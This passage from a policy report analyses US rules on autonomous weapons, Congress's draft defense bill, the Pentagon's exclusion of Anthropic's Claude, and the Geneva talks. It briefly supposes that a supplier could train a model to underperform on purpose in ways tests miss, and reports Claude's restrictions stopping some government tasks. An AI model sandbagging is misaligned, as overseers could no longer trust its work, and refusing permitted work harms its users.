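The revision made approval easier to obtain without removing the main checks. It added a flowchart, a working group and an office to which the services can apply. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought it was meant to give program managers "a green light". By Scharre's reading, the revision also tightened some limits. He concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon without limits on where and how long it operates, and that it must review an approved weapon again after a major change.

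### When the tanks scatter

Scharre calls the definition of a specific target group the most significant clarification in the new text because it helps to distinguish semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. However, the definition leaves unclear whether the tanks in Just Security's hypothetical drone swarm scenario are still the group that the operator selected once they have scattered.

One can reasonably argue that they are, because the operator meant to destroy those vehicles, and they are the same vehicles after they drive apart. Searching for them would not in itself make the drones autonomous, since semi-autonomous weapons may search too.

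The difficulty is telling those tanks from others. Suppose each tank can drive at 30 kilometres per hour in any direction. After *t* hours it could be anywhere in a circle of π × (30*t*)² square kilometres. Doubling the time quadruples the area, from 314 square kilometres after 20 minutes to 1,257 after 40.

If the circle contains ten tanks from the formation and ten of the same model from another unit, a drone that attacks the first one it finds has an even chance of hitting a tank the operator selected. The drone is autonomous because it is searching an area for a model of tank rather than for the specific tanks the operator selected. A smaller search area would probably contain fewer tanks from other units, but the drone still couldn't tell which ones came from the formation.

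The answer should therefore depend on what information the drones have. If a surveillance drone has followed each tank since the operator chose the formation and passes its position to the swarm, the operator's selection still holds. If the swarm has only an old location and a picture of the tank model, its software is making a new selection. The 2023 wording supports this reading because it defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement. The 2012 version called it a "determination" that someone or something was to be engaged, which sounds more like an order.

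The directive also requires a drone that can't complete the attack as intended to stop or get more input from the operator. The drone could send back a picture of the scattered tanks and wait for an answer, but if jamming prevented this, it would have to give up the attack. This rule works well if the operator intended to attack a formation in one place. It helps less if the operator meant "those tanks, wherever they go", because the swarm could then treat the search as part of the original order.

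The classification determines whether senior officials review the weapon. If the designers intend the swarm to keep hunting without a reliable way to recognise the original tanks, it has an autonomous mode and needs both reviews. They have to decide this long before the swarm is used in combat. A commander cannot later order an exempt swarm to hunt this way without specific approval, because the directive forbids using an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption.

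Which formation an enemy tank belongs to generally matters less under the law of war, since enemy tanks in any formation are military targets. The greater danger is that the swarm attacks a friendly tank or a civilian vehicle it mistakes for a tank. Just Security warns that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for such an unlawful strike. It calls on the Pentagon to explain how tightly an operator must define a target group. A limit on how old the sighting can be would help, as would a rule that someone must watch the targets until the attack.

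### Can a flexible standard be tested?

The US government has defended the vagueness of "appropriate" since at least 2016. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it argued that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. Requiring a person to approve every shot could leave a ship defenceless against a salvo of missiles, but allowing automatic fire wherever it was useful would be far too loose for a drone that targets people in a town.

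Horowitz also rejects the main alternative, "meaningful human control", because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons allow. He finds autonomy easier to justify on "cleaner" battlefields, which have fewer things that software could mistake for a target.

Human Rights Watch replies that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it. The complaint about who determines it is only partly right, because the three officials must verify that the design allows enough judgment when a weapon needs senior review. It is much less clear who decides for exempt weapons.

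The first complaint is stronger. Weapons differ, so one fixed level would not suit them all, but that is no reason not to fix a level for each. Speed limits vary from road to road, and drivers can still find out what they are. For each weapon, the Pentagon could set a maximum search time and area, list the permitted targets, limit how often the weapon may mistake something else for a target, and specify when an operator must confirm an attack.

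The directive already has parts of such a system. It limits attacks in time and area, and makes the research under secretary responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Officials may have set precise figures in classified papers. If so, they could test whether the standard is met, but the public still could not.

Suppose one weapon searches an empty stretch of sea for warships for ten minutes, and another searches a town for armed men for nine hours. Horowitz himself thinks it would be much easier to show that software can identify ships than to show that it can judge whether a person is a combatant. But if the second weapon passed its tests and legal review, the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would not oblige the officials to refuse it.

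Human Rights Watch would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people. That rule is fairly easy to check and would exclude the second weapon. Human Rights Watch would also ban weapons that operate without "meaningful human control", but Just Security considers that phrase as ambiguous as the American one, so adopting it instead would not make the policy testable.

### Trump's order for a new version

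On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the defense secretary to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year, although its usual rules allow a directive to stay in place for up to ten years.

The memorandum does not specify which clauses to change. It requires the update to respect the chain of command and to follow the administration's general AI policy, which includes eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The senior reviews could therefore change if officials regard them as unnecessary.

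The same policy requires military AI to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". Applied strictly to weapons, this requirement would be tougher than the present directive, because nobody could correct Horowitz's air-to-air missile after launch. The Pentagon probably won't read it that way, since one of the main attractions of autonomous weapons is that they can fight without a radio link.

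Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that month (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). He warned against shortening tests, weakening safeguards or reducing the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether it had studied how an enemy might cause an accident in order to turn a host country against American bases.

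These are practical objections, and the British Tornado incident shows that an automated American weapon can kill allies. Gallego had asked for answers by 26 June but had received none when he spoke to NOTUS. He also argued in the interview that removing people from the kill chain makes it easier to go to war. That objection applies to the existing policy as much as to any update, because the Pentagon has been free to develop such weapons since 2012.

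Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to make human judgment a legal requirement. The Patriot case is also a reason for caution here.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest known. Lawmakers may learn of a change before the public does, because the Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change.

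CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) recommends that the update cover the software that directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Its proposed definition would include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, such as a program that assigns targets to a swarm and orders the attack. This would close a gap, because the software could make the important decisions while each drone only carried out its commands. But the definition would not cover a system like Maven as long as an officer approves each target, even if each approval takes only 20 seconds.

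## Congress: writing human judgment into law

A defense secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09 alone, and President Trump has ordered Hegseth to do so. Changing a law requires both chambers of Congress to pass a new one and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put much of the directive into law. The committee had not tried to regulate this technology before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

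The committee put its AI rules in the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defense policy bill. LawAI, a research institute, calls the annual bill one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. The Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and includes substantial parts of another by Mark Kelly. The committee approved the whole defense bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it despite the AI rules, citing its $1.15 trillion price, according to Small Wars Journal.

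None of this is law yet. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares with a Senate version that was still the committee's. A new House text dated 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), refers to a joint explanatory statement, which the two chambers normally issue with an agreed compromise. Both chambers still had to pass that text and Trump had to sign it. The final act may therefore change or omit the Senate committee's June wording.

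### What a law would fix in place

The committee's text would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the same phrase as in the directive. NOTUS points out that the text does not specify what that judgment would involve. A law would keep a later defense secretary from deleting the phrase, but the Pentagon would still decide what counts as appropriate.

Putting the directive into law would not add a requirement for a person in the loop, so it is an overstatement that the amendment would effectively override Trump's order by blocking the removal of people from the kill chain, as Small Wars Journal claims. The firmer gain is that the Pentagon could no longer abolish the senior reviews as "unnecessary barriers", because the committee would codify the existing review process. According to an unofficial summary by PolicyRisk, the Senate bill would also require rules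 on testing and human oversight before prototyping, a stage that the directive leaves largely unregulated.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked both armed services committees for a stricter rule under which service members would hold "final decision-making authority" over lethal autonomous weapons. It cited Vice President JD Vance's calls to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands. Even this wording doesn't specify when the final decision takes place. A soldier who launches a Harpy makes the last human decision at launch, possibly nine hours before the strike.

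### When the radio link fails

The committee would require human supervision, ways to intervene in or stop an attack, fail-safes for manual control, monitoring data, records of how the system selected targets, testing, and a register of failures and near misses. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Kelly introduced in the U.S. Senate on 4 June 2026, sets out similar rules in more detail.

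These rules are hard to apply when jamming cuts the radio link to a drone that can choose its own targets. The table follows the committee's list and draws on Kelly's wording. Its right-hand column gives what a strict reading would imply.

| Rule | What it would require of the jammed drone |
|---|---|
| Supervision | A second link that still works, or an end to the attack, because nobody can watch the drone |
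| Intervention | A way to stop without a command, such as breaking off automatically when contact ends |
| Fail-safe | Manual control by another route, such as a fibre-optic cable or a radio on another frequency |
| Monitoring data | A warning to the operator that contact has ended, and advance information about what the drone will do next |
| Records | A memory that survives the strike, because a jammed drone cannot transmit its data and a one-way drone destroys itself |
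| Testing | Trials under jamming and spoofing (false signals), repeated after major software updates |
| Register of failures | A report if the drone chose a target its commander did not intend, even if it never fired |

The records and the register could both fail in the same strike. If the drone hits the wrong truck while out of contact and its memory burns, its operator may never learn that there was something to report. A recorder tough enough to survive would add weight and cost to a weapon valued mainly for being cheap. A partial solution is to store the drone's settings and the operator's orders before launch, along with everything the drone sends until the link fails. That would show what the operator allowed the drone to do, which nobody could establish for the Kargu-2 in Libya.

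Kelly's bill also has a large loophole. Its design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the rules on supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that supervision is not appropriate for a drone it designed to work without a radio link, which would make the rule weakest for the weapons that most need it.

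Congress could close the loophole with a law that revives the 2012 directive's rule on lost links and extends it to all attack drones. A drone that lost contact with its operator could then finish an attack on a target the operator had already picked, but not start another. Such a law would remove one of the main military reasons for building autonomous weapons, so it would be much harder to pass than a rule about "appropriate" design.

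Kelly's bill is stricter than the directive in two other respects. It would require the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to certify any weapon "capable of" selecting and attacking targets without supervision before the Pentagon fields it. An Altius drone that can choose targets might therefore need certification even if its users promised to approve every strike.

The bill's design rules also cover any "artificial intelligence capability" the Pentagon operates, which would include Maven. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the system's targeting data and the operator's actions, as far as practicable. After a strike like the one in Minab, investigators could use these records to find out whether the software recommended the site and what the reviewing officer saw.

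Kelly's bill would not prohibit automatic defences designed to intercept incoming threats, provided human supervision remains part of their design. Patriot would probably qualify, although it mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 2003 despite human supervision.

### The House version and the separate bills

The House committee's version would tell the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues. It is less specific and defers more to the department, according to the Arms Control Association. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Pentagon's guidelines would have to cover decision-support software, such as AI used for operational planning, target development, choosing weapons and recommending attacks. That would fill the gap that leaves Maven outside the directive, but the Pentagon would write the guidelines and could later weaken them.

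The Senate text may also cover such software, though accounts of it differ. Bloomberg Law reports that it would ban using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, while NOTUS reports that the ban covers planning attacks. If NOTUS is right and an officer approved a target from Maven's list after 20 seconds, there would be a legal question about whether 20 seconds was enough judgment for that target, which the law would leave open.

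Democrats introduced several narrower or stricter bills around the same time:

- **Kirsten Gillibrand** proposed to ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), deals more broadly with "secure and accountable use" of AI by the Pentagon. She is also behind some of the provisions in the defense bill.
- **Adam Schiff** proposed design and safety rules in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). They would cover semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so a weapon would not escape them just because an operator picks its targets.
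- **Elissa Slotkin** put forward a separate proposal on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association found the committee's text less specific than the other Democratic senators' proposals in its protections against domestic surveillance.
- **Mark Kelly** worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam on his bill. Besides the rules for weapons, it would establish a Pentagon office to prevent and respond to civilian harm, work that the department has been cutting back.

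The committee took most from the bill with the best-placed sponsors. Reed is the senior Democrat on the committee, and Coons holds the same position on the panel that writes the Pentagon's budget. Their bill had a better chance of acceptance, but the Pentagon already uses the bill's central standard.

### The nuclear launch rule

One of the committee's rules on weapons would prohibit the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", with no exception for design or circumstances. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023, including Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican.

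In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress had already taken the smaller step of adopting a statement of policy rather than a prohibition. Under that policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires positive human action. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and gave neither country a way to check on the other.

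Agreement probably came more easily here because the armed forces would give up so little. A drone that chooses its own target can keep fighting through jamming, and an army may want that ability thousands of times in a war. A nuclear launch is a single decision, and a president has strong reasons to keep it. It is also fairly clear whether a person ordered a launch, whereas an attack drone's software can gradually take over the choice of target.

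The main argument for automating a launch is that a surprise attack could kill a country's leaders before they ordered a response. The United States has other protections against that danger, such as hard-to-find missile submarines and a line of succession to the presidency. An American ban can also make sense without a Chinese or Russian one. It would prevent American software from starting a disastrous war by launching after it mistook a false alarm for an attack, even if an enemy's software could still make the same mistake.

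But the rule covers only the decision itself. A president might have only minutes to respond to a report of incoming missiles, and software might have produced that report. The Patriot crews in 2003 had a similar problem on a much smaller scale.

Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting would have covered earlier steps in the process, but the committee left it out. One likely reason is that "targeting" covers many tasks. Analysts may use software to find mobile missile launchers in satellite images, estimate how much damage a warhead would do, or plan a missile's route. A complete ban would stop the Pentagon from using AI even to find errors in a target list. A narrower rule could allow software to search and calculate but require people to verify each target using evidence that did not come from the software. Nuclear planners have time to do this in peacetime, but they would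 need to recheck mobile launchers in a crisis.

### Rules without enough testers

The committee would make the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The director's office evaluates weapons independently of the officials who buy them. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

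Suppose the armed forces introduce ten autonomous weapons in a year, and each receives three major software updates. The office would need to run 40 tests, ten before fielding and 30 after updates. If its old budget paid for exactly 40 tests of equal cost, the reduced budget would pay for about 13. The Pentagon would have to delay weapons, shorten the tests, or decide that fewer updates count as major.

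Time is a problem even with enough money. If engineers change a drone's software every four weeks and each retest takes six, the version that has passed is always out of date. Hegseth wants this kind of rapid change. Testers could keep up better by automating routine checks and saving field trials for changes that affect how the drone recognises or chooses targets.

Congress could reject the cut. It could also make testing cheaper. The House text of 8 December has a section on a repository of test facilities and regional test hubs. The House Armed Services Committee described an earlier version as a way to help the services test weapons more efficiently. Shared facilities would help, but people would still have to design the trials and judge the results.

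According to PolicyRisk's summary, the head of the proposed robotics command would become the main operational tester of robotic and autonomous systems. That officer would know how soldiers use drones, but would also be under pressure to get them into service quickly. The separate testing office would be more likely to report a fault that the command would prefer to fix later.

### Adversaries and the push to use more AI

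Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that lawmakers also have to consider what adversaries are doing. He warned that a policy on AI may be out of date six months after officials write it. That is a reasonable argument for keeping technical details in a directive, which the Pentagon can update faster than Congress can amend a law. It is a weaker argument against having a law at all, because Congress passes a defense bill every year and can use it to correct the previous year's mistakes.

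The objection is also stronger against some rules than others. Russia gains no obvious advantage on the battlefield if American drones go through better tests or if the Pentagon keeps a register of their failures. It might gain one if American drones had to break off their attacks whenever they were jammed while Russia's V2U kept searching for targets. Even then, American forces could use cable-guided drones or send weapons against targets that operators had chosen before launch. Military exercises could test whether those alternatives are good enough.

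The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of this technology and largely supports the wider use of generative AI and AI agents. Regulating a weapon is compatible with buying more of it, and soldiers may be readier to use drones that have passed hard tests. However, commanders can easily count the drones they have fielded but not the accidents that testing has prevented. If the Pentagon rewards officers for wider use, they will have less reason to hold back a weapon that is almost ready.

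### Keeping soldiers' skills

The proposal on essential fighting skills by Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton would require only a study. It would not require anyone to be retrained if skills decline.

Kelly's own bill would go further. It would require regular tests of whether operators can identify targets, assess threats and carry out attacks by hand. Operators would also have to train without satellite navigation and with poor communications, and retrain when the software changes. They could report doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal.

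To measure how regular use of AI affects operators' manual skills, the Pentagon could switch off the software in units that use it every day and in similar units that rarely do, compare their performance, and repeat the test a year later. The results would be directly relevant to the fail-safe rule, because manual control is of little use to an operator who has not identified a target by hand for two years.

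## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier's limits on military use

Four months before the Senate committee voted on its rules, the Pentagon tried to remove a limit on autonomous weapons that Anthropic had put in its contracts. Anthropic, the American supplier that makes the Claude AI models, refused, and the Pentagon then excluded Claude from its systems. Two federal courts have reached opposite results, and the litigation continues.

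### What the limit covered

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic's rules for military users always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The rules allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also listed operational planning, modeling and simulation among existing uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

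Amodei described the prohibited weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and select and engage targets automatically. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy, and thought that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical. He objected to running fully autonomous weapons on current AI models without proper safeguards.

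The Pentagon's directive has no category called "fully autonomous". The table applies Amodei's description to four possible uses of Claude.

| Use of Claude | Status under the limit |
|---|---|
| Proposing targets for an officer to approve | Allowed |
| Guiding a drone to a target that its operator picked | Allowed |
| Selecting and attacking targets while a person watches and can intervene | Probably allowed, though "lethal autonomous warfare" could cover it |
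| Selecting and attacking targets with nobody in or on the loop | Prohibited |

The limit would therefore not have stopped Claude from doing the kind of work Maven did in Iran. It also applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon could build a fully autonomous weapon with other software. Just Security said it knew of no reports that US forces had deployed an offensive weapon of that kind. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, neither restriction had held back the military's use of the company's models.

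### From the January instruction to the exclusion

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this demand a general rule. His memo, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". As Defense One (2026) explains, AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy is policy, not law, so this contract term alone would not oblige the Pentagon to follow the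 directive.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By an undisputed account in the court record, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but demanded that it accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in public on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government then acted quickly:

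- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it had nothing to do with defense.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed formal determinations under two procurement laws.
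- **5 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the prohibition to defense contracts.

The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read the Pentagon's letter as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. The letter arrived on 4 March. That day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was still exchanging draft contract language with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

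### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. It needed two cases because one of the laws requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict.

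The final rulings came a month apart. The table compares the California order with the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | A procurement statute that dates from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk? | "An adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
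| Why did Hegseth act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one before the measures | Yes, a hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The exclusion stands, by two votes to one |

The difference between the statutes explains much of the disagreement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Washington judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about the older, narrower definition. But the judges held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive.

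The courts disagreed about Hegseth's reasons. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the Washington court's majority pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that Hegseth acted only when negotiations broke down. The California court, answering a similar argument, said that the contract limits had also existed for years without trouble, and that the punishment followed a public refusal. The timing does not show which court was right, because Amodei refused the disputed term and criticized the Pentagon in the same statement. The ban on all business with contractors is better evidence of punishment, since the Pentagon did not need it to remove Claude from its own systems. The Washington court was ruling on the narrower exclusion, for which a contractual motive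 is more plausible.

Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, raises a similar concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

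The full court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Could Anthropic stop Claude in a war?

Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. This appears to be wrong about any version already in use. The District Court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it.

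Anthropic has more influence over the next version of Claude, because training affects what the model will refuse to do. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. One known case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon could keep an old version it trusts, but the judges said it cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

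The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. These tests should easily reveal a model that refuses to plan a strike, but they might miss one that does the work slightly worse than it could. Any supplier could train a model to underperform in this way, including one that had accepted "any lawful use". Government lawyers conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models, but argued that the difference was trust.

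### Who should set the limit?

Anthropic argues that language models make mistakes, which are more dangerous when a model acts without supervision. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. Anthropic also claims the right to decide what it sells and on what terms. For these reasons, it would not yet supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons, but it offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

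The Pentagon could reply that it should judge reliability by testing the finished weapon, in conditions its supplier may never see. Amodei's public statement gave no error rates. A claim about "today's" models also becomes outdated as they improve, so a contractual ban could outlast the problem it was meant to address. This is a good reply if the Pentagon's checks are strict. But officials can waive the directive's senior reviews, and the Pentagon wants to cut the budget of its independent testing office.

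The Pentagon argues that commanders must be able to carry out lawful orders, and that the officials who give those orders answer to an elected president, whereas a company does not. It also argues that if forces depend on a model, a refusal in wartime could put lives at risk. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, said in a statement that a company should not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

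Michael cited two incidents as grounds for that fear. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, this was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

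The strongest answer to the Pentagon is that refusing to sell for one purpose is not a veto, because the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. A limit announced in advance also lets planners avoid relying on Claude for the prohibited task. Judge Karen Henderson argued in her dissent that the 2018 law was not meant to punish "honest and upfront enforcement" of a supplier's restrictions.

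That answer works less well if the two sides disagree during a war about what the limit means. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it could hardly replace it quickly, and a ship's crew with seconds to fire has no time to ask a company for permission. A contract could deal with this by requiring the supplier to keep providing the model until a court or arbitrator had settled the dispute. Amodei had offered to keep Claude available during a handover, but on Anthropic's proposed terms.

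He also called Hegseth's two threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. They are less contradictory than he suggested, because an army can depend on a product and distrust its maker. The government's later conduct is harder to reconcile with serious distrust. According to news reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, around April.

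### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. It also provides that the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons in any case where" the law, a regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control".

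OpenAI's public commitment is broader than its contract clause. *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, gives the commitment as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no exceptions. The contract clause depends on rules that OpenAI does not write. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, the Pentagon could argue that for many weapons no policy "requires human control". The Pentagon is also rewriting that directive.

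OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It runs the model only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and does not install it on devices such as drones. This rules out one of the main military uses of autonomy, controlling a drone that has lost its radio link, because the drone could not reach a model in a distant data center. It does not prevent a cloud model from assigning targets to a swarm while the link still works. OpenAI says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines, but its software may not be able to detect from a request for a target list whether an officer will review the answer. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", though he was writing about a direct rival on the day he lost the Pentagon's business.

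Google and xAI also supply models to the Pentagon, and Hegseth's January instruction covers their contracts too. If a contract said only "any lawful use", human control would depend on the law of war and whatever policy the Pentagon chooses to keep. A supplier that wants further limits has to negotiate an additional clause, as OpenAI did.

### Can a contract keep a person in the decision?

A contractual limit is hard to enforce if the supplier cannot see how the customer uses the product. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts or see the risk scores that the military version of its product recorded for them. The District Court therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic would have learned of a breach only if an official, a contractor or a journalist revealed it. It could ask questions, but the Pentagon cited one of them as a reason to exclude the company.

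An inspector with security clearance could check the records without showing them to the company. The contract would have to give the inspector access to the records and specify what happens after a breach. If the only remedy is to withdraw Claude, doing so would confirm the Pentagon's fear of losing it during a war.

Even a perfectly enforced limit covers only one company's product. Suppose four suppliers have good enough models and each has an 80% chance of refusing a particular use. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 41%. If the threat of exclusion lowers each supplier's chance of refusal to 50%, that chance falls to 6%. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

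A supplier's limit can still delay a use and bring it to public attention. The Arms Control Association links the Senate's interest in autonomous weapons to unease over the administration's changes to AI policy, and describes the Anthropic dispute as part of the background. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 makes such limits riskier for suppliers. It requires the Pentagon to ensure that no company has "the capability to prevent use of" an AI system on which military missions depend. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, including their work as subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*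 interprets the rule as an attempt to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic.

The wording does not clearly prohibit every limit on use. A company that cannot see or block prompts arguably has no "capability to prevent use", even if its contract forbids some uses. OpenAI's safety software may be more likely to fall under the prohibition, because a filter that blocks requests does have that capability. A single refusal might also fall short of the repeated "pattern of conduct" that the memorandum requires, though the Pentagon would be the first to judge that.

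The memorandum also orders the Pentagon to adopt models from several suppliers faster. This would reduce the risk of depending on one company while still letting suppliers set limits, because a headquarters with three working models could lose one and keep operating. It would also weaken each supplier's limits, since officers could give a task that one company prohibits to another company's model.

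## The Geneva talks: an international rule on human control

A treaty could set one rule for every country that joined it, whereas Anthropic's limits covered only its own models and an act of Congress would bind only the United States. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two years drafting an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, but they did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

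The talks began as informal meetings. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Countries that oppose a treaty could accept this wording, because the elements might go into a treaty or a political declaration, or lead to neither.

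### Ban some, restrict the rest

Most delegations now favour a two-tier plan. In the version the Red Cross proposed in 2021, the first tier bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second tier allows other autonomous weapons but limits their targets, the area and duration of their use, and how much they may operate without supervision.

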